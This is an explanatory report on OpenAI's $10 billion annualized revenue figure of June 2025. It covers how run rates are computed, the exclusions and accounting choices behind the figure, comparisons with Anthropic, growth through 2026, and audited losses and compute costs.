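# OpenAI's $10 billion in annualized revenue, June 2025

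## What OpenAI announced and what the $10 billion counted

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. By mid-2025 its sales came from three sources. Individuals could use ChatGPT for free or pay a monthly subscription for a more capable version. Employers bought ChatGPT business products, mostly as subscriptions priced per employee account. Software developers paid for the API, an interface for running OpenAI's models inside their own products, according to how much they used it.

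On 9 June 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company's "annual recurring revenue" had reached $10 billion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reaches $10B in annual recurring revenue as ChatGPT adoption accelerates* (2025) reported the same day that the figure covered all three sources of sales but excluded large one-time deals and licensing revenue from Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed those exclusions to Reuters, whose report Daily Sabah published as *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion*. The same report puts the figure for December 2024 at about $5.5 billion and says the company lost about $5 billion in 2024.

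OpenAI announced the $10 billion figure in a press statement, with no accompanying accounts. Neither report divides the figure among the three sources or identifies the month it was based on.

### From one month to a year

"Annual recurring revenue", or ARR, is a term from the subscription software business, where it means the yearly value of the subscriptions that customers currently hold. OpenAI's number also took in API sales, so "annualized revenue" or "run rate" describes it better: revenue over a short recent period, scaled up to twelve months. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, gave the usual rule when they reported an earlier OpenAI figure for The Information, a technology news site:

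annualized revenue = one month's revenue × 12

Dividing $10 billion by 12 gives about $833 million, roughly OpenAI's revenue in the month it used for the calculation. Reuters' *OpenAI hits $12 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2025), published at the end of July, likewise equates $12 billion a year with $1 billion a month.

So OpenAI had not yet received $10 billion, though some early headlines suggested it had. Paoli (2025), in *Mark Cuban says OpenAI ‘earned every penny’*, correctly reported a run rate, but the Fortune headline referred to "the $10 billion in revenue they just achieved". Reuters took the number as a sign that OpenAI was on track for its 2025 revenue target of $12.7 billion, which is a calendar-year total rather than a run rate. For a company growing this fast, one month's revenue times twelve is well above the revenue of the previous twelve months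 and, if growth continues, below that of the next twelve.

The choice of month matters because its revenue is multiplied by 12. OpenAI announced the figure on June 9, so the base period was most likely May, or perhaps the four weeks up to early June. Muppidi reported in *Sources*, a March 2026 report for The Information, that OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12. Taken literally, that method covers only 48 weeks of a 52-week year. If OpenAI used it in June 2025, the $10 billion figure implies revenue of $833 million in 28 days. That is a pace of about $10.9 billion a year, which the announcement would have understated by about 8%.

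*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a slightly different method, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report of December 2026. OpenAI starts with what its current subscriptions bring in over a period such as a month or a quarter, then adds a projection of a full year's usage based on recent data. The result may be the same if the projection is just recent monthly usage times twelve, but it would be higher if OpenAI assumes that usage will grow. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates its run rate, and that companies can start from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

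In the polemic *Annualized Enron Rate*, Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the AI industry, argues that a company can pick its best period to annualize, so the resulting number will never show a decline. Zitron also repeats a newsletter's story about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival. Two figures for its July 2026 run rate reportedly circulated among investors. One multiplied revenue from the trailing 28 days by 13, and the other, which was higher, multiplied revenue from 31 July alone by 365. The story is hearsay, but the definition of a run rate doesn't rule out the second calculation.

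### How much of it recurs

"Recurring" describes the ChatGPT subscriptions in the $10 billion much better than it describes the API sales. A subscription renews each month unless the customer cancels, so this month's subscribers are a decent guide to next month's. API use doesn't renew automatically, and a developer who finds a cheaper model can switch today and owe nothing next month.

Zitron goes further and holds that usage-based sales "mean very little when annualized". That seems too strong, because total usage across thousands of developers can be fairly steady even as individual customers come and go. The objection is stronger where a few customers dominate, as they do at Anthropic. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an account of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, reports that two unnamed customers each brought in 12% of its 2025 revenue and that most of its large customers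 had no long-term contract. Anthropic is also the clearer case of a company whose "recurring" revenue mostly isn't recurring. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue from usage at about $3.8 billion and from subscriptions at $789 million, or roughly 17% of the total. Without a similar split for OpenAI in June 2025, we can't tell how much of the $10 billion was recurring in the strict sense.

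### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI named its two exclusions without defining them. Licensing revenue from Microsoft most naturally means what Microsoft paid for the right to use OpenAI's models and sell them itself, notably to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service. This income depends on one contract and on another company's sales, and it can end suddenly. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports that OpenAI stopped receiving money from Microsoft's Azure sales of its models around April 2026, when the two companies updated their commercial agreement. A run rate that included this money would have dropped then, even if ChatGPT subscribers and developers had kept paying OpenAI the same amount.

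Leaving out large one-time deals keeps them from inflating the annualized figure. If a customer made a one-time payment of $50 million in the base month, multiplying by twelve would turn it into $600 million of annualized revenue, $550 million more than OpenAI would receive. Two such deals could have raised the June figure by more than a tenth.

Both exclusions made the $10 billion smaller and steadier, so in this respect OpenAI was being conservative. Later figures may not have the same scope. Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August 2026. According to Dina, a person with knowledge of that figure told The Information that it included the former Azure revenue. If that is the licensing revenue OpenAI excluded in 2025, the two figures are not quite comparable.

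The $10 billion is also what customers pay before any costs are subtracted, including the computing needed to serve them, staff salaries and the training of OpenAI's next model. A company's annualized revenue can therefore double while its losses grow.

### Gross and net

A further choice concerns sales through partners. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which bills the customer, keeps a cut and passes on the rest. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the accounting with a sale of $100. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, which is gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is net reporting. Anthropic's partners keep about 16%, on a Reuters estimate in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized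 revenue nears $50 billion*. With that cut, the same sale looks like this:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's cut, recorded as an expense | $16 | none |
| Left for the AI company | $84 | $84 |

Gross and net reporting leave a company with the same money but produce different revenue figures, and a run rate counts only revenue. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that which method applies depends on the company's role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, or seller, and the cloud provider as its sales channel. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers either method acceptable so long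 as a company sticks to it, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. Problems arise when someone compares one company's gross figure with another's net figure.

OpenAI itself had complained about this in April 2026, when its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's ARR was about $8 billion too high (Fortune, 2026). According to Gizmodo, the correction would lower Anthropic's figure from more than $30 billion to $22 billion and put it back behind OpenAI, then at around $24 billion. The cloud partners' 16% cut can't easily explain a correction this large. Even if all of Anthropic's $30 billion had come through those partners, 16% of it would be $4.8 billion. Grossing up was only one of Dresser's objections, so the others may account for the rest, but it's also possible that the partners' cut had risen since 2025 or that her estimate was too high.

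### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

Five months later, the same difference affected reports of OpenAI's own revenue. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. On 8 October, the Financial Times put it at almost $50 billion, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was the September figure OpenAI had given investors. Mills then wrote that the higher number came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's.

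Accounts differ on who made the attempt. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event. The Financial Times attributed the attempt to OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that the number had not come from the company. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September. However, Zitron quotes a Financial Times passage saying that OpenAI described the $70 billion as a "net" figure when the paper asked about it in September.

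Friar's 70% growth figure allows a rough check of the $50 billion and $70 billion totals, which imply starting points of about $29 billion and $41 billion at the end of June. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, according to the Reuters report that KSL carried. That is just under $27 billion a year, so the lower starting point fits much better. The higher one is close to the mid-August figure of more than $40 billion, which still included the old Azure revenue, so one guess is that the investor applied the right growth rate to the wrong base. Grossing up alone is unlikely to explain the $20 billion gap. If partners kept 16% of the sales OpenAI made through them, those sales would have to total $125 billion for the partners' cut to reach $20 billion. For grossing up to explain the gap, partners would have to keep a far larger share of OpenAI's sales than of Anthropic's, or the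 $70 billion would have to include sales from which OpenAI received nothing.

### Anthropic's $3 billion

In June 2025, Reuters compared OpenAI's $10 billion in annualized revenue with the $3 billion that Anthropic had recently passed, and took the difference to show how far ahead OpenAI was. But the two companies counted revenue differently. Anthropic's figure was gross, while OpenAI's excluded Microsoft licensing and, if OpenAI already followed its later practice, included only its own share of certain partner sales.

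The mismatch had little effect on Anthropic's figure at that point. Sales through Amazon and Google reportedly made up 32% of its revenue in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Subtracting a 16% cut from those sales lowers Anthropic's $3 billion to about $2.8 billion and raises OpenAI's lead from 3.3 times to about 3.5 times. Adding the excluded Microsoft revenue to OpenAI's figure would widen the lead further, but nobody outside the companies could calculate by how much from the announcement. Reuters was right about who was ahead, and the raw ratio probably understated the lead. The mismatch mattered far more in 2026, when the two companies were close enough for the accounting method to affect which looked bigger.

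Later figures support the $3 billion as an annual rate. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, according to the listing documents cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That averages $262 million a month, or $3.1 billion a year, for a business that earned most of its revenue from usage fees. OpenAI was still private in December 2026 and had made no such filing, so its $10 billion could not be checked in the same way.

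## How the figure grew, and how it compares with booked revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to about $50 billion in September 2026, then stopped rising. OpenAI published few of the figures in between. The press got most of them from unnamed people, and they did not all cover the same revenue.

Sources disagree about the starting point. The Irish Times (2024), carrying a Financial Times report, put the run rate at $2 billion in December 2023, while The Information put it at $1.6 billion in late 2023. Inquirer Business' *OpenAI hits $2-B revenue milestone* (2024) gave both figures without explaining the difference. OpenAI later used the higher figure in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, where Friar (2026) listed $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025.

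The June 2024 and June 2025 figures count different revenue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI On Pace for $3.4 Billion in Annual Revenue, CEO Says* (2024) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff about $3.2 billion of the $3.4 billion came from OpenAI's own products and about $200 million from access to its models through Microsoft's Azure. The $10 billion figure for June 2025 excluded Microsoft licensing, so the comparable number for June 2024 is probably $3.2 billion. On that basis, revenue grew 3.1-fold over the following year instead of 2.9-fold.

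The table's figures for later dates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, and from two news articles, RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Both articles relay other outlets' reporting.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion to $2 billion | The Information; The Irish Times |
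| June 2024 | $3.4 billion, including Azure | Bloomberg Law |
| December 2024 | $5.5 billion | Daily Sabah |
| June 2025 | $10 billion, excluding Microsoft licensing | Daily Sabah |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | RTÉ |
| End of February 2026 | over $25 billion | RTÉ |
| Mid-August 2026 | over $40 billion | PYMNTS |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | Mills |
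| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | Forlini |

### How fast it grew

Between December 2024 and June 2025 the run rate went from $5.5 billion to $10 billion. Over six months, that works out as follows:

annual growth factor = (10 / 5.5)² ≈ 3.3

doubling time = 6 months × ln 2 / ln(10 / 5.5) ≈ 7 months

Small changes to the inputs change the annual growth factor a lot. If the $10 billion figure was for May, the interval was five months and the factor is 4.2. If OpenAI started from the $6 billion that Friar later gave for 2024, the annual factor calculated over six months is 2.8.

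Epoch AI reduced this problem by fitting a curve to many reported figures. It compared a model with one constant growth rate against a model whose rate could change once, using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The second model scored better, with the change at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8-fold a year before the change (90% interval 9.5 to 20.0) and 3.2-fold a year from then until August 2025 (3.0 to 3.4). So the $10 billion figure roughly matched a trend that had begun about a year and a half before the announcement.

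The interval is probably too narrow, because Epoch AI obtained it by resampling the reported data points, which can't correct for errors that many of them share. The sources also disagree most at the break. Using the endpoints alone, growth to August 2025 is about 3.3-fold a year from a start of $2 billion and about 3.8-fold from $1.6 billion.

Still, the fit predicted well at first. Epoch AI expected annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. At the fitted growth rate of 3.2-fold a year, $13 billion would reach $21.1 billion in five months, and the reported figure was $21.4 billion.

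### What drove the growth

Most of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 came from ChatGPT. According to New York Times reporting quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion that year, up from $700 million in 2023, and other businesses' use of its technology to bring in $1 billion. By the June 2025 announcement, OpenAI had 3 million paying business users, up from 2 million in February, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI doubles annual revenue to US$10b in six months*.

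Friar explains the growth differently, saying that revenue follows the supply of computing capacity. OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar argues that more compute would have brought faster growth. That may be right for periods when OpenAI couldn't meet demand. But the figures for these three years are also consistent with the reverse explanation, that OpenAI obtained more compute because it had, or expected, more customers.

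In 2026 the growth came increasingly from businesses and coding. The Information credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with boosting first-quarter revenue. By August, according to PYMNTS, subscriptions and a new advertising business were contributing too. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that newer models, including image models, raised API revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the enterprise business had doubled during the quarter and now supplied more than half of revenue. If the enterprise run rate doubled while the total rose 70%, the rest of the business must also have grown, by 40% to 50%.

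### Missed targets, a rebound and a stall

The path through 2026 was much less smooth than the one before it. Extending Epoch AI's 3.2-fold rate from the $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 gives a yardstick:

| End of month, 2026 | On a 3.2-fold trend | Reported or implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | $26 billion | over $25 billion |
| June | $38 billion | about $29 billion |
| September | $51 billion | about $50 billion |
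| November | $62 billion | about $50 billion |

The June value of $29 billion is implied by Friar's statement that the run rate grew 70% over the third quarter. Data from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, supports this value. Sacra puts growth from the end of June to mid-August at 35%, which would bring the run rate to about $40 billion.

Growth slowed in the spring. At the end of March, OpenAI said its revenue was $2 billion a month, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). That is $24 billion a year, no higher than the February figure, though OpenAI was clearly rounding. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), the reason given was that Anthropic had gained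 ground in coding and among business customers. ChatGPT had also missed a goal of one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025, and subscribers were still cancelling at a troublesome rate.

OpenAI made up the lost ground over the summer. Brockman told staff that the run rate had risen more than 20% in July alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, steep price cuts and a focus on AI agents that automate work.

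Growth then stopped, and the run rate at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier. It was also about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectation, which implies that the company had expected roughly $62 billion, almost exactly in line with the 3.2-fold trend. OpenAI had also forecast $70 billion or more by the end of the year. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) covered that target in October. Reaching $70 billion from $50 billion would take 40% growth in December.

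The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed a disappointing debut for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Neither individuals nor businesses had raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Forlini also points to competition, including Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, but those two can explain little of the stall because Neon arrived in late November and Ergo in December. Anthropic's hold on business customers is a better explanation. OpenAI's price cuts may also have contributed, since customers can use more and pay the same, but no published usage data shows whether that happened. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing quickly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. ChatGPT advertising had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, according to 박, or about 6% of the total.

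### Checking the run rate against booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records under accounting rules for a period that has ended. Because a growing company's earlier months are smaller, its booked total for a year falls short of its year-end run rate:

| Year | Run rate at year end | Booked revenue | Booked as share of run rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $5.5 billion | $3.7 billion | 67% |
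| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $13.07 billion | 61% |
| 2026 (October forecasts) | $70 billion | about $35 billion | 50% |

The booked figures for 2024 and 2025 come from audited accounts that Zitron describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The 2026 forecasts come from 董, who relays them from Bloomberg and also reports a similar gap at Anthropic, which booked about $4.6 billion in 2025 against a run rate above $9 billion. Growth alone can produce gaps like these, without anyone exaggerating. If revenue grows steadily by 3.2-fold over a year, the year's revenue is 59% of the run rate at its end. Treating the year-end run rate as the year's revenue overstates that revenue by about half for 2024 and by nearly two-thirds for 2025.

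A better test is whether the run rates add up to the booked total. If annualized revenue rose at a constant exponential rate through 2025, revenue for the year would be:

(21.4 − 5.5) / ln(21.4 / 5.5) ≈ $11.7 billion

OpenAI booked $13.07 billion, about $1.4 billion more. So the annualized figures didn't overstate its sales that year, and may have understated them.

Timing probably explains about half the gap. The formula treats $21.4 billion as the pace on the last day of December, but a run rate based on December's revenue describes the whole month. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month, from $458 million in December 2024 to $1.78 billion in December 2025, the total for 2025 would be $12.4 billion, which leaves about $0.7 billion to explain.

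Revenue that OpenAI excluded from its run rate could account for the rest. According to Zitron, Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's main backers, paid it $867 million. Zitron doesn't say what the payments were for, so it is unclear whether they were the kinds of revenue OpenAI excluded. If the $303 million was the excluded Microsoft licensing revenue, including it would have raised the $10 billion by only about 3%.

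The Information, citing financial disclosures to shareholders, reported that OpenAI booked about $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025. If the annualized run rate was $5.5 billion in December 2024, $10 billion in May and $12 billion in July, and grew at a steady rate between each of those months, revenue for January to June would be about $4.2 billion. The two totals agree to within rounding, which is good evidence that the $10 billion figure reflected real sales at about the stated pace.

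This check also gives some evidence of how OpenAI calculated the figure. If OpenAI had calculated each run rate by multiplying four weeks' revenue by 12, the first-half total would be about $4.6 billion, more than it booked. Using a calendar month's revenue fits better, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue* says that OpenAI multiplied its current monthly revenue by 12, but the inputs are too rounded to settle the question.

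Since the first half fits well, most of the unexplained $0.7 billion must come from the second half. A large payment not counted in the run rate could explain it, and so could sales that rose early in the autumn and then levelled off.

OpenAI booked $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as much as the June 2025 run rate implied for a full year. A run rate rising from $29 billion to $50 billion implies about $9.7 billion for that quarter, so the two measures again agree.

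Despite the autumn stall, OpenAI could still meet its 2026 forecast of about $35 billion in booked revenue. Sacra gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second, which brings the first three quarters to $22.4 billion. If the run rate stays at $50 billion, the fourth quarter adds $12.5 billion and the year comes to $34.9 billion, even though OpenAI would miss its year-end run-rate target by $20 billion. The stall would instead reduce revenue in 2027, which would start from a lower base.

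### The $125 billion projection for 2029

OpenAI beat its $12.7 billion revenue target for 2025 by about 3% and narrowly passed the $13 billion that Cyprus Mail (2025) reported as its aim that September. In February 2024, according to The Irish Times, OpenAI believed it could more than double its $2 billion run rate in 2025. That expectation was far too low, as the run rate was more than ten times as high by the end of 2025.

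At the time of the $10 billion announcement, OpenAI was aiming for $125 billion in revenue by 2029. Chang and Hsiao's *OpenAI annualized revenue doubles to US$10B, eyes profitability by 2029* also reported this goal. Reaching it from the $13.07 billion booked in 2025 requires growth of 76% a year for four years. OpenAI's booked revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and, if the forecast holds, will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026. It would then need to grow 53% a year for the next three years. OpenAI could still reach the goal after a sharp slowdown, though not after a lasting stall. Even if sales stayed at a $50 billion pace throughout 2027, growth of 58% in each of the following two years would be enough.

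The Decoder reported in June 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for $174 billion in revenue in 2030. By February 2026, the forecast reported by Fortune (2026) was $280 billion. Reaching that from $35 billion in 2026 would require 68% growth a year for four years. If revenue were flat in 2027, it would have to grow 100% a year for the remaining three.

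## Losses and computing costs set against the revenue

In June 2025, news reports often set the $10 billion beside OpenAI's loss of about $5 billion in 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annual Recurring Revenue Leaps 82% Compared to Last Year* did so, following CNBC, and Quartz opened its story with the same two numbers. The $10 billion was an annualized rate reached in about May 2025, while the loss was for all of 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was only $3.7 billion. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI was losing 50 cents for every dollar of sales.

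The figure of about $5 billion for OpenAI's 2024 loss also seems to have started as a forecast. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) attributed the projected loss to a New York Times report from September 2024, about three months before the year ended.

Better figures became available in June 2026, when Zitron published leaked numbers from OpenAI's audited accounts. The Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had never released audited accounts to the public, and it declined to comment on the leak, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

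### The audited accounts

Zitron gives these figures, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss, all owners | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

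OpenAI's total costs were $12.48 billion in 2024 and about $34 billion in 2025. Cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering what OpenAI sold, was mostly for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Research and development spending, which includes training new models, exceeded revenue in both years, so OpenAI would have lost money even if serving its customers had cost nothing.

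The operating loss is the best measure of how the business did, because the net loss is misleading in both years. For 2024, OpenAI assigned $3.74 billion of its net loss to "noncontrolling members capital". Zitron couldn't tell what this meant. The term usually means that outside investors own part of a subsidiary and so bear part of its losses, but the subsidiary has still spent the money. The remaining $5.09 billion matches the figure in the June 2025 reports, but the operating loss was over 70% larger than that.

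Two large adjustments moved the 2025 net loss in opposite directions. The first was a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, explains that investors held convertible rights instead of ordinary shares until OpenAI finished restructuring as a for-profit corporation in October 2025. US accounting rules treated those rights as liabilities. The liability grew as OpenAI's valuation rose, and the increase counted as a loss although no cash left the company. The Financial Times's source put the charge at roughly $30 billion, perhaps leaving out the warrants, and did not expect it to recur.

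The second adjustment assigned $21.82 billion of the loss to other owners. Zitron's headline that losses rose nearly eightfold is correct for the net loss attributable to OpenAI, but the operating loss rose 2.4-fold.

About half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were charges from Microsoft, its main supplier of computing capacity. They came to $17.2 billion:

- $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training
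- $6.05 billion in cost of revenue
- $527 million in sales and marketing
- $42 million in general and administrative costs

OpenAI hadn't necessarily paid all of this by the end of the year, when it owed Microsoft $3.64 billion.

### Losses per dollar of revenue

Dividing each year's operating loss by its revenue gives:

2024: 8.78 / 3.70 ≈ $2.37 lost per dollar of revenue

2025: 20.92 / 13.07 ≈ $1.60 lost per dollar of revenue

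Both ratios are far worse than the loss of 50 cents per dollar of revenue that the June 2025 figures suggested, though the ratio was improving and seems to have kept improving in 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports a third-quarter adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, or $1.09 per dollar. The second-quarter ratio was about $1.50.

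The $1.09 isn't directly comparable with the $1.60, because the adjusted loss leaves out pay given in shares, which US accounting rules count as a cost. With that pay included, the third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). That is $1.35 per dollar of revenue, a fairer comparison, although it covers a single quarter and the figures are unaudited. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567 million on $16.96 billion of revenue, or about 3 cents per dollar.

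OpenAI now loses less per dollar of revenue but much more in total. Its operating loss in those three months was larger than in all of 2024.

### Gross margin and the cost of free users

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue:

2025: (13.07 − 7.50) / 13.07 ≈ 43%

The same calculation for 2024 gives a margin of 28%. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* uses these margins to argue against Zitron's long-held view that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. If customers pay more than they cost to serve, enough growth could eventually cover fixed costs such as training. Obsolete assumes that the cost of revenue includes serving people who use ChatGPT for free. They made up the great majority of users in February 2026, when about 50 million of the 900 million weekly users were subscribers.

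That assumption is probably wrong, at least in part. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion served paying users. The full amount is more than the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, which probably also includes the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. At the reported rate of 20%, that share would be about $2.6 billion. Together with the $4.5 billion for paying users, it makes $7.1 billion, nearly the whole cost of revenue before counting any inference for free users.

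Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI records free use under sales and marketing, since the free version of ChatGPT is its main form of advertising. This would help explain why that line grew fivefold in a year. The difficulty is that Microsoft's charges made up only $527 million of it. Other cloud companies would have had to serve most of the free users, or OpenAI must record some of the cost under research. The choice makes no difference to the operating loss, but it changes the margin a great deal:

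| Costs subtracted from 2025 revenue | Margin |
| --- | --- |
| Inference for paying users | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | 43% |
| All inference, without the revenue share | 33% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus about $4 billion for free users | 12% |

The highest of these is close to the 70% "compute margin" for October 2025 that Fortune (2025) described in December. This internal OpenAI measure counts only the cost of serving paying users. Even the lowest, 12%, is positive, so Obsolete's main point holds, but a margin that thin leaves little to pay for research.

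A positive margin also has to last long enough to repay the cost of developing a model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025, and spent $4 billion of it on inference. The remaining $2 billion was well below the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. The shortfall was probably larger, because they assumed $15 billion of research and development for the year and the audited figure was $19.18 billion. But some of that research will also have helped later models.

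### Did inference cost more than OpenAI earned?

Seven months before the audited accounts came out, Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, made a much more damaging claim. Leaked documents put OpenAI's inference spending on Microsoft's Azure at $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. They also gave quarterly revenue-share payments to Microsoft that add up to $865.8 million. Zitron used the 20% rate to work back to revenue:

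$865.8 million / 0.20 ≈ $4.33 billion

On these numbers, inference cost twice OpenAI's revenue. Zitron called the $4.33 billion revenue figure a minimum, but he also saw no way for OpenAI to reach the $13 billion it expected for the year.

OpenAI's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was probably about $8 billion, so the $4.33 billion figure is a minimum well below the likely total. The company brought in about $4.3 billion in the first six months alone. It booked $13.07 billion for the full year, so if it had earned only $4.33 billion by September, it would have needed $8.74 billion in the fourth quarter. Even its year-end run rate of $21.4 billion implies only about $5.4 billion a quarter.

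One reason, according to TechCrunch as cited in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, is that Microsoft also owed OpenAI roughly 20% of its own revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The leaked payments were what remained after subtracting this amount. This may not be the full explanation, because adding back all of the $303 million that Microsoft paid OpenAI in 2025 raises the nine-month floor only to about $5.8 billion. Perhaps some of OpenAI's sales were exempt from the revenue share, or the audited accounts treat the offset amounts differently.

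Zitron's figure of $8.67 billion for inference is still more than the corrected revenue of $8 billion. But Microsoft's charges outside research and development came to $6.6 billion for all of 2025. If both sets of documents are right, at least $2 billion of the Azure inference must be in the research budget. That is plausible, because researchers also run models, for example to generate training data. The $8.67 billion is therefore a poor measure of what it cost to serve customers. On the audited figures, OpenAI's customers paid more than it cost to serve them, even if that cost includes about $4 billion for free users.

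### The computing bill and the cash to pay it

Most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went into developing models. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. It based these figures on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and it had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. Of the research and development money, Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

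Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is well above the roughly $35 billion of revenue the company expects that year.

Fortune reported that in February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, after earlier citing more than $1.4 trillion in commitments. A presentation from July put the total at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the July figure covered "infrastructure" as well as computing power, so part of the increase may come from a change of definition. Even $600 billion averages $120 billion a year over five years, more than three times OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue.

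OpenAI used up $8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. Its operating loss was more than twice as large, partly because that loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. Microsoft credits also covered much of the cost of training, according to TechCrunch.

The gap between the two measures has since narrowed. OpenAI forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, but by December it expected to burn $45 billion that year and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). 杨 attributes the spending to computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

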